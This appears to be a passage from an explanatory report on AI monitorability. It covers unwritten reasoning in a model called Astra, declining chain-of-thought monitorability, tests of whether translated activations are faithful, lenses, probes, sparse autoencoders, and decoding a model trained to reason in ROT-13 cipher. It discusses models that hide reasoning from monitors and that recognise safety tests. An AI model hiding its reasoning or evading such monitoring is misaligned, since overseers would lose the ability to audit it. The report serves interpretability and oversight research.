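| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average across all of them. GSM1k contains problems much like the one about the eggs, so the model evidently no longer needs to write "3 × 12 = 36" to get 31. It can also follow a chain of ten lookups without writing down any of the steps. The number puzzles remain difficult, perhaps because a choice in one square affects so many others.

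Astra does even better when meaningless text follows the problem. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, accuracy rose by about 12 points. Like the pause tokens in the Coconut experiments, the numbers let the model do more computation in parallel without adding serial steps. Two models with the same opaque serial depth can therefore do quite different amounts of computation without writing it out.

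Human time is an imperfect measure of how much a model reasons without words. A person might spend twenty minutes deriving the answer to a science question that a model recalls, so a twenty-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra does twenty minutes' worth of silent reasoning.

### Better base models or deeper ones?

Pachocki said he expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Two months later he co-wrote an OpenAI study of what those reasons might be, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

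Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Reasoning without words improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

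Better prediction would plausibly bring more silent reasoning, because much human writing gives a result without the working. To predict "31" straight after the question about the eggs, a model has to do the arithmetic within one forward pass, and pretraining rewards it for learning to do this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what their finished versions can do without a chain of thought. The post adds that architectural changes, such as the looping reported in Astra, can increase this ability further.

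General capability is the better explanation for the years before Astra. The time horizon was doubling about once a year while the depth of open models barely changed, so models seem to have been fitting more reasoning into a similar number of steps. Models can also grow without getting deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. It had 91 billion parameters, and their software put its depth at 4,096. The figure for Gemma 3 12B, a conventional model with far fewer parameters, was 11,268. They used a shorter text for the larger model, which accounts for a little of the difference. This evidence is indirect, because the depths of closed models are secret.

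Astra's jump is harder to explain. Extra depth should help most when each step depends on the one before. Astra's perfect score on chains of lookups fits that, but its small gain on sudoku doesn't, and its gain on graduate-level science may come as much from knowledge as from reasoning. Redwood Research says only that the public evidence is consistent with depth having played a significant part in making Astra harder to monitor.

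The two explanations also overlap, because a better architecture can itself lower perplexity, so a correlation with perplexity could include some of the architecture's effect. Comparing models of equal perplexity but different depth would help separate them. Until someone does that with models of Astra's size, it seems most likely that looping added to an existing trend. If so, a ban on looping would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning but not stop it.

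### Monitoring by late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unwritten reasoning may not account for all of the difference, since Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, the drop in flags is weaker evidence of better alignment because Astra is also harder to monitor.

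*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of this decline from outside OpenAI. It draws on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, and reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

Reporting has improved in one respect. The 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and publish the results, and Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers now file this information with the EU's AI Office. But the paper's main aim was to keep the chain of thought informative, and developers are now preparing to rely on it less. OpenAI says its results on Astra show the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and according to draganover, Anthropic is also discussing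 moving beyond it.

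## What would count as a faithful translation?

Any auditing technique that goes beyond the chain of thought has to read vectors, and researchers need a way to tell whether a reading is right. In 2017, Andreas and colleagues proposed testing whether a vector and its translation give a listener the same beliefs. This test doesn't require parallel texts. Recording people and networks in the same situations would not have produced such texts, because the two might send messages that serve different purposes.

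### Matching beliefs

In the game with two cars at an intersection, let xₐ be the speaker's situation and x_b the listener's. A listener who receives a message z can use Bayes' rule to work out where the speaker probably is:

β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′ₐ) p(x′ₐ, x_b)

The sum runs over every situation x′ₐ that the speaker could be in, and p(z | xₐ) is the probability that a speaker in situation xₐ sends z. The message can be a vector or a phrase, since the formula only requires knowing when speakers use it. The mismatch between a vector z_r and a phrase z_h is then

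q(z_r, z_h) = E[D_KL(β(z_r, x_b) ‖ β(z_h, x_b))]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The average covers the contexts in which speakers would use the messages. The best translation of z_r is the phrase with the lowest q.

Conventional machine translation would instead pick the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the network sends z_r. It could pick a phrase like "not sure" just because people say it often. Matching beliefs can select a rare phrase if it fits better.

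To build their dictionary, Andreas and colleagues fitted one model to predict a network's message from its situation and another to predict a person's. Their software then draws a pair of situations at random, along with other situations the speaker might have been in. It calculates how likely each alternative is given the network's vector, and how likely it is given each candidate phrase. It averages the divergence between the vector's probabilities and each phrase's over many draws, and keeps the phrase with the lowest average. The candidates come from a fixed list, such as the 50 most common two-word descriptions of birds, so the method cannot compose a new phrase.

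They tried it on three games. In two of them, the speaker has to tell the listener which of two colours, or which of two bird photographs, is the target. The third is the driving game, for which they recorded 382 games between paid volunteers who could send up to three words at a time. The table shows the percentage of the time that the listener identified the speaker's situation from a message, where guessing would give 50%.

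| Speaker, listener and method | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to network, no translation | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Person to person, no translation | 83 | 77 | 77 |
| Network to person, matching beliefs | 86 | 75 | 57 |
| Network to person, conventional method | 72 | 57 | 45 |
| Person to network, matching beliefs | 73 | 60 | 61 |
| Person to network, conventional method | 70 | 55 | 45 |

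The listening "person" was a simple program fitted to human data, and it agreed with real people 77 to 83 per cent of the time. The colour result is still striking, because the program did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own words. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the network had found a better way to describe colours and that the translation preserved it. The driving result is only a little better than guessing. When a network shared the road with a replayed human driver, matching beliefs raised the average reward only from 1.49 with the conventional method to 1.54. Two networks together earned 1.93.

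A translator could aim to give the listener the right belief or to produce the right action, and these aims can conflict. Suppose one language has a word for each of three shapes, while another can only describe a shape as having "few" or "many" sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, but the other many-sided shape is small. If the speaker sees a hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only the false translation "few" reliably leads the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

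They also proved that this choice can cost only so much in cooperation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener picks the best action given its beliefs, and q is at most D, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the gap between two beliefs with a divergence of D to √(D/2). The expected reward of any action then differs by at most that much between the two beliefs. A listener who acts on the translated belief can misjudge both the action it takes and the action it gives up by this amount, so it can lose up to √(2D) in total. At D = 0.005 the loss is at most 0.1, but at D = 0.5 it could be the entire reward. The guarantee also applies only to an idealised game with one message and one action.

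### When the listener is the model itself

Andreas and colleagues remarked that any network with an encoder and a decoder can be viewed as playing a communication game. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, similarly divides a language model at an activation into the layers that compute it and the layers that turn it into output. The later layers are then the listener. In a model that feeds its vectors back in as input, the listener is the next forward pass.

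The belief formula can't be applied directly to a language model because two of its inputs are missing. The probabilities for phrases came from people who had played the same game, but no person has passed half-finished work between the layers of a network. The speaker's situation was also on record, as a colour or a square on a grid, whereas nobody has an independent record of what a language model has worked out so far, such as part of a multiplication. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) shows how useful such a record is. Its networks learned to translate between human languages without parallel texts by describing pictures to each other, and ranked the correct word first 56 per cent of the time. The pictures made this possible because a picture of a dog, for example, can connect an English word to a German one.

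The listener's beliefs are a problem too. As Harding points out, a single message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. Researchers can calculate exactly what the later layers do to the numbers in a vector, but they learn little from this about which properties those layers extract. They have to rely more on how the vector affects the model's behaviour, even though the hexagon example shows that a false description can go with the right behaviour.

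Jacovi and Goldberg's common definition of faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe this process directly, so they use substitute measures that may capture different things and lead to different conclusions. A translation can be judged by four separate standards. It meets the standard of *identification* if it carries enough information to pick out the vector, *truth* if each of its claims is true of the vector, *use* if the model goes on to use what the text names, and *completeness* if the text leaves out nothing important.

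Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 = 408 in its internal vectors, and a person or program examines one vector and reports that it holds 340. This is plausible because the model could have added 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It could also have subtracted 72 from 480, or worked digit by digit.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a network that seems to do the latter. They trained it on four-digit multiplications with written steps, which they removed a few at a time, much as in Coconut's training. The steps included the same kind of number as 340, such as 48 and 360 for 12 × 34. The finished network got every answer right without writing any steps. Bai and colleagues found that it stored products of single digits and then combined them into running sums. By their equations, 17 × 24 goes through 28, then 20, then 4, whose last digits give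 408 from right to left. The number 340 never comes up, so a reader who had seen the training texts would probably have been wrong to report it, despite having good reason to.

### Identification

Researchers can test identification by giving the report to a second model and checking whether it can rebuild the vector or pick it out from others. "It is holding 340" would probably fail, since a model computing 34 × 10 could produce the same report. "It is multiplying 17 by 24 and holding 340" would do much better, even if the model was working digit by digit, because naming the problem might be enough to identify the vector.

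Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise this objection to systems that train one model to describe vectors and another to rebuild them from the descriptions. They distinguish clauses that identify a vector from clauses that characterise what it does. They write that a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did that night. They accept that a characterising clause can affect the rebuilt vector, but the clause improves the score if it brings that vector closer to the original, whether or not the clause is true.

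Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests claims one at a time by changing a single claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets:

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

where r is the quality of the reconstruction from text z. If changing 340 to 350 causes a large enough drop, Dingeto calls the claim grounded. A grounded claim can still be false. Two models trained together might come to use "340" as a private code for something else, such as the length of the problem. A true claim can also be ungrounded, if the second model can work out 340 from "17 by 24" anyway.

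### Truth

Researchers could test whether the vector contains 340 with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in activations. They could train one on many other multiplications and see whether it reads 340 from this vector. However, the notes *Probes and Validity* warn that a probe can learn the task itself. If the vector contains only 17 and 24, a powerful enough probe could compute 340 from them. As a control, researchers could train similar probes for numbers that belong to other methods, such as 480. If those work equally well, the probes are probably doing the arithmetic. Researchers could also test the original probe on 12 × 34. The answer is also 408, but the corresponding intermediate number is 360, so a probe that detects only the answer couldn't tell the two problems apart.

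The model's mistakes may be even more useful. Suppose it answers 398 because it added 68 to 330. A true report would be "330", but a reader guessing from the question would still say "340". Harding holds that a vector represents something only if it could in principle misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this belongs in the definition, but errors are a good way to test a reader in either case.

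Researchers can also alter the vector so that it encodes 350, and the report should change to match. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) applied such a test to explanations of facial expressions. When a facial movement was removed, an ordinary description model stopped mentioning it only 6 per cent of the time.

Numbers are an easy case because researchers know what 17 × 20 is. They have no known answer for checking a claim that the model "suspects a trick question". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls its better descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody has the ground truth about the underlying computation.

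### Use

Even if the vector contains 340, the model could have recalled 408 and computed 340 as a by-product. To test this, researchers can replace 340 with 350 and let the model continue. If it adds 68 next, it should answer 418. If it still answers 408, it did not depend on this copy of the number, though it may have kept another copy elsewhere.

Šekrst and Geld use a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their benchmark for this kind of test. The researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

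It is hard to edit one property of a vector without affecting others, because a vector stores many properties together. Harding shows how an edit to one can damage another, so that the model fails for a reason unrelated to the claim. An answer of 512 would suggest such damage. A specific wrong answer that researchers predicted is much better evidence than a general loss of accuracy. Even 418 leaves some doubt, because the edit could have added ten to an answer the model had already computed. Researchers would therefore also need to check that the vector did not contain 408 before the edit.

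Researchers may not know which part of the vector to change, but the report can help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld propose using this method to check characterising claims. If changing 340 to 350 in the report doesn't change the rebuilt vector, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. Otherwise, researchers can add the difference between the two vectors to the activation and look for 418.

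### Completeness

A translation could correctly report that a vector contains 340, and the model could use that number, yet the translation could omit that the vector also contains 68. *Bypass Observation* (2026), a proposal for reading models layer by layer, treats some omission as inevitable, because a vector can hold many overlapping features and a short text has to select among them. In a small example from UniReps' *Neural Babel*, one network sends another 12 numbers to tell it which objects to select. Once the part common to all the messages was subtracted, messages for the same rule, such as "red", had an average similarity of only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The messages evidently carried something besides the rule, perhaps details of the particular objects. Translating each of them as "red" would be correct but would omit that extra information.

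Suppose a model is computing 17 × 24, and the translation of one of its vectors mentions only the partial product 340. Researchers could keep the part of the vector that encodes 340 and replace the rest with values from other multiplications. If the model still answers 408, it needed nothing else from that vector to get the answer. If it fails, the translation probably left out something necessary, such as the other partial product, 68.

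The result would cover only the behaviour the researchers tested. The vector might also contain a sign that the model recognises the problem from a safety test, and changing 340 to 350 would not reveal this. Such a sign could make no difference to the multiplication but matter a great deal to an auditor, so which omissions are important depends on why someone is reading the vector. Šekrst and Geld likewise want stricter checks where a mistake would do more harm. They would accept a known error rate for exploratory work, but in an audit they want a claim about what a vector does to pass an intervention test before it is accepted.

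## What can be read by matching a vector to words or known features?

The simplest methods compare a vector with directions whose meaning researchers already know or can work out. A direction might represent a word in the model's vocabulary, a property chosen in advance, or a pattern that a second network learned to detect. These methods produce lists of words or scores rather than sentences.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

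Every language model already contains one device for turning vectors into words, its output layer. This layer holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the token's vector by the residual stream, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

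logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the table of token vectors, norm rescales h as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers and the vocabulary had three words, with vectors (1, 1) for "36", (1, 0) for "eggs" and (0, 1) for "shop". If we leave out the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) scores 3 for "36", 2 for "eggs" and 1 for "shop". Softmax converts these scores to 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the lens's top word is "36", whatever the model goes on to write.

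This skips the remaining layers. It works fairly well near the top of the model, because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. Lower down, the model may store the same content in different directions. If an early layer held "36" as (1, −2), the scores would be −1, 1 and −2, and the lens would give "eggs" a probability of 84 per cent.

The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, is meant to correct for this. It learns a separate adjustment for each layer, replacing h with Ah + b before the output step. The online chapter *The Jacobian lens* explains that A and b are trained to make the reading match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. This is a drawback for studying intermediate steps. At a layer where the model has calculated 36 but not yet subtracted the broken eggs, the tuned lens scores better if it outputs "31" than if it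 outputs "36".

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change between layers without training on the model's predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect that a small change in an activation would have on later outputs. To a first approximation, a change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final vector at position t′ in proportion. The matrix of derivatives that gives these proportions is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

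J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t] for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In the toy model, suppose J for the early layer turns any vector (a, b) into (−b, a). It then turns (1, −2) into (2, 1), and the reading is "36" again.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with how it was using the concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to isolate the general readiness. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also show a word that the model might eventually use but is not about to write.

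Completing the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying a spider without naming it, and the lens showed "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The reading meets the standard of use because it predicted the result of this edit. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings at successively later layers.

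The lens can correctly show information that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, the lens showed "Spanish" whichever question followed. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed its answer when it had to name the language, and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information it needed for that was evidently stored elsewhere.

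Reasoning seems to depend more on what the lens can read when the model doesn't write it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. This harmed the model's answers on GSM8k much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. If newer models work the same way, a lens may be able to read some of the reasoning that has disappeared from their chains of thought.

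### How much better are the newer lenses?

The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens finds interpretable words where the logit lens does not, though Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens useful and only somewhat less reliable. Neither is very informative in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens was worse than both at revealing unspoken intermediate steps, because it tended to show the final answer instead.

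The improvement may not extend to small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked it 11,184th at the earliest layer and in the top nine only at the last. The J-lens also did worse on a task chosen because the theory behind it predicts that it should do better. The replication fitted the lens on 30 texts and then on 150, far fewer than Anthropic's thousand, but going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. The result matters for neuralese because many experiments with continuous thoughts still use GPT-2.

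*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes the J-lens's poor readings at early layers to errors that build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some terms, such as the factor that rescales each vector, as constants during this calculation. The table shows the layer at which each lens first gave a relevant word.

| Text the model is reading | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
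|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital city | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan", in a question about Michael Jordan's sport | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | against | 4 | never |

These are selected examples. Across whole test sets, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). The earlier readings also seem causally relevant. On 30 questions with an unspoken middle step, nearly every model lost more accuracy when the R-lens direction for that step was removed than when the J-lens or logit lens direction was removed.

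The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced in October, deals with another source of noise. The J-lens gives every position in the training texts equal weight, although some contribute very erratic derivatives. The J++ method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

J⁺⁺ = Σ_c w_c J_c

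In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the clusters that give bad readings. The method also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it takes no more computation to apply than the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey say that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but they don't quantify the gain in their short announcement.

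### Reading a model that thinks in cipher

A lens would be most valuable if it could recover reasoning that people cannot read in a model's text. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this with a model that reasons in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Because they knew the cipher, they could check every result, but they gave the decoder no information about it.

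None of the open models they tried could reason coherently in ROT-13 when asked to, so they trained one to do it. They collected responses to ordinary user questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. They converted the reasoning to ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and trained the same model on about 85,500 of these examples. The training made only small, constrained changes to the network and left its input and output vocabulary tables unchanged.

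The test used 50 questions that take several steps to answer. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, the model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. When it reasoned in cipher, the model answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly. In its encoded text, it named the right person 73.5 per cent of the time and the right state 83.7 per cent of the time, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

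The logit lens could read much of this reasoning. As the model spelled out an encoded word, activations in the later middle layers matched the English word. The match was best around layer 58 of 80, and in layers closer to the output, cipher text replaced the English. In one transcript about Theodore Roosevelt, layer 40 gave fragments such as "Roosevelt uda ington velt Rough Ree se White wap". Layer 58, after filtering, gave "figure out who president was 190 early 190 s". The model seems to have kept thinking in something close to English and converted it to cipher in the final layers.

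Fang and Marks built a two-step decoder to turn these fragments into prose. Software first takes the lens's top token at every position and drops repeated words. A small language model, Llama-8B, then receives the list as a "corrupted" transcript and reconstructs a readable paragraph. A larger model, Llama-70B, scored the decoder by rating the paragraph's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10.

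Layer 58 scored much higher than layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence tokens improved the score significantly. Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as "substantial" but give the scores only in a chart. The scores measure general similarity, not the share of statements decoded correctly, and the sample transcripts show why this difference matters.

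In one sample, the model's reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton as secretary of state in 2009, but the decoded version began with Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush. The lens had repeatedly shown the token "Cond", perhaps because the model also considered Rice, who held the office until January of that year. The lens's output mentions Obama but not Bush, so Llama-8B must have added Bush. In the sample about Sally Ride, the model recalled that she went into space in the 1980s. The decoded version instead said she was born in 1951, which is true but was not in the reasoning. It also concluded that she was born in Sacramento, whereas the model had said only California. The lens recovered most of the right words, but Llama-8B connected some of them wrongly.

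ROT-13 is also an unusually easy code to break this way. Each encoded word stands for exactly one English word, and the model could already reason with the English words. Training put little pressure on it to change that reasoning, since converting the spelling late in the network was enough. The output table still contained the English vocabulary, so the lens could use it unchanged. Fang and Marks acknowledge that light training on translated text may have preserved the original model's representations. They expect a code developed through reinforcement learning to be more complex and to match English less closely.

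A continuous thought doesn't spell out a word, and the mixture of half-finished steps it holds may not correspond to any token. The ROT-13 model, by contrast, passed all its reasoning through text, even if people couldn't read it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lens can recover disguised English, but weak evidence about vectors that never stood for words.

### Probes

A probe asks whether an activation contains one particular property. To build one for "the model suspects a trick question", researchers would collect activations from cases where they believe the property is present and cases where they believe it is absent. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b, and the probe reports

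p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Another common method skips the fitting and takes the average activation with the property minus the average without it.

Fang and Marks used this simpler kind on the ROT-13 model. They recorded its activations at the end of the plain words "Sally Ride", subtracted activations for random words, and measured how closely the vectors in the encoded reasoning matched the resulting direction. The similarity peaked where the cipher text discussed her. The probes worked best around layer 20, long before the logit lens could read anything. A concept can evidently be present in a vector well before it is close enough to a word for the lens to read, so an empty or garbled lens reading doesn't show that the vector is empty.

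Some of this sensitivity comes from probes having an easier task. A probe that separates ten athletes picks from ten answers, while a lens must rank the right token above tens of thousands of others. The drawback is that someone has to choose the probe's possible answers in advance.

Detecting a pattern is also weak evidence that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken middle step in 90 questions and split each probe's direction into two parts. The first part could be expressed in J-lens directions and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the whole. Swapping only that part changed the model's answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they also held the first part fixed. Most of the pattern the probe had learned to recognise therefore had little effect on the answer.

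### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for properties that nobody has named beforehand. It is a small network that learns to split each activation into a few active features, chosen from a collection of many thousands, and then to add them back together:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The entries of f are the strengths of the features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. In its basic form, the training minimises

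|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. An activation from the egg problem might split into one feature for numbers in the thirties, one for food and one for something being taken away.

These features come with numbers but no names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can also apply a lens to the feature's direction to see which words it promotes. The two methods can disagree. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description based on when the neuron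 is active doesn't mention John. A feature labelled from its examples could be misdescribed in the same way.

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field misread this evidence and can study neurons directly. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, which supports part of Cammarata's argument.

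Even if they are right, anyone reading neuralese would still need a way to take a vector apart. The vector that a model feeds back is the sum of what many neurons and attention operations have written, so several concepts can overlap in it even if each neuron contributes only one. Anthropic researchers were still extending sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) presented a version that works on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But the company's interpretability team has since shifted its priorities away from decomposing models completely and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

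### What these readers miss

None of these methods reliably shows how concepts are related. A lens reading of "36", "5" and "31" fits both 36 − 5 = 31 and 31 + 5 = 36. Gurnee and colleagues call their view of the model's contents a bag of concepts, and think it plausible that the model organises the concepts in ways the lens can't show. A probe can test for a relation, such as whether the model is subtracting 5 from 36, but only if someone has thought to test for it. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that produce whole sentences.

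Lenses in particular have trouble with ideas that need more than one word. The J-lens shows "prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text that a model reads, as two separate tokens, which the reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues have derived directions for some longer phrases but expect that the method can be improved. More abstract ideas may be spread so thinly over many tokens that none of them stands out. Small numbers are also a problem, even though each has its own token. Swapping one number word for another usually failed to change the model's answer as predicted, perhaps because the model calculates with a form of the number that differs from the word. This is a drawback for reading continuous thoughts, because feeding vectors back has made the clearest difference in arithmetic.

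The J-lens also misses much of a vector. Its directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Most sparse autoencoder features fell outside those directions, and these features mainly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* treats the space that the directions define as only a hoped-for approximation to the model's working memory.

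Some of what the lens leaves out affects behaviour. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths and broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readings unless the model had to report the length or use it to answer a further question. Someone who already suspected that the model was counting could have trained a probe to look for the count. A sparse autoencoder might have found the count without anyone suspecting it, but as one or more unlabelled features among thousands, which someone would still have had to recognise.

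## Can a second model describe activations in sentences?

Language models are well suited to turning vectors into sentences because they do it whenever they write. Researchers have therefore had a second model, usually a copy of the first, describe the first model's activations. They call this second model an activation verbalizer. Unlike a lens, it can describe how the concepts it names are related.

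### Asking the model directly

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. Researchers record an activation, run the same model on a new prompt that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's vector with the activation. For the egg problem, they might insert an activation at X in the prompt "Explain X in one sentence". The model then continues the text as if X were a word with the activation's meaning.

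Models can describe activations to some extent without being trained to, but a vector from a late layer is very different from anything the bottom layer normally receives. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put such vectors in place of a word's embedding, a copy of the model that hadn't been trained for the task wrote nonsense. As with Coconut, the solution is to train the model to use these vectors as input.

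### Questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer in the usual way, researchers need activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has those. In *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), researchers instead choose in advance what an activation should contain. In one training example, a user tells an assistant to make its next response a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. Because the researchers know the instruction, they can ask how the assistant engages the user and write an answer that mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The verbalizer learns to give that answer from the question and the assistant's activations.

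Pan and colleagues call these pairs pseudo-labelled because the answer describes the instruction and they assume that the activations reflect it. Their decoder did better than competing probes on tasks with known answers, such as uncovering a hidden system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues later named such models activation oracles, and found that these models answered better if they were first trained to reconstruct text from activations. This training can use any text. In one version, the model receives a single activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

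In both exercises, the right answer comes from text that the researchers already have. No such text exists for an intermediate result that a model never wrote down, so an oracle has to generalise from what it learned about text. The question can also suggest the answer. If researchers ask whether a model has inferred that the user speaks Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible reply without using much information from the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

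### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, learns to rebuild an activation from a more restricted code, as a sparse autoencoder does, but its code is a few short paragraphs of English. It needs neither a question nor an answer key. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev developed a closely related method at the same time as Anthropic.

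An NLA is built from copies of the model that researchers want to read:

1. The target model is frozen, so training never changes it. It reads ordinary text, and software records its activation h at one chosen layer.
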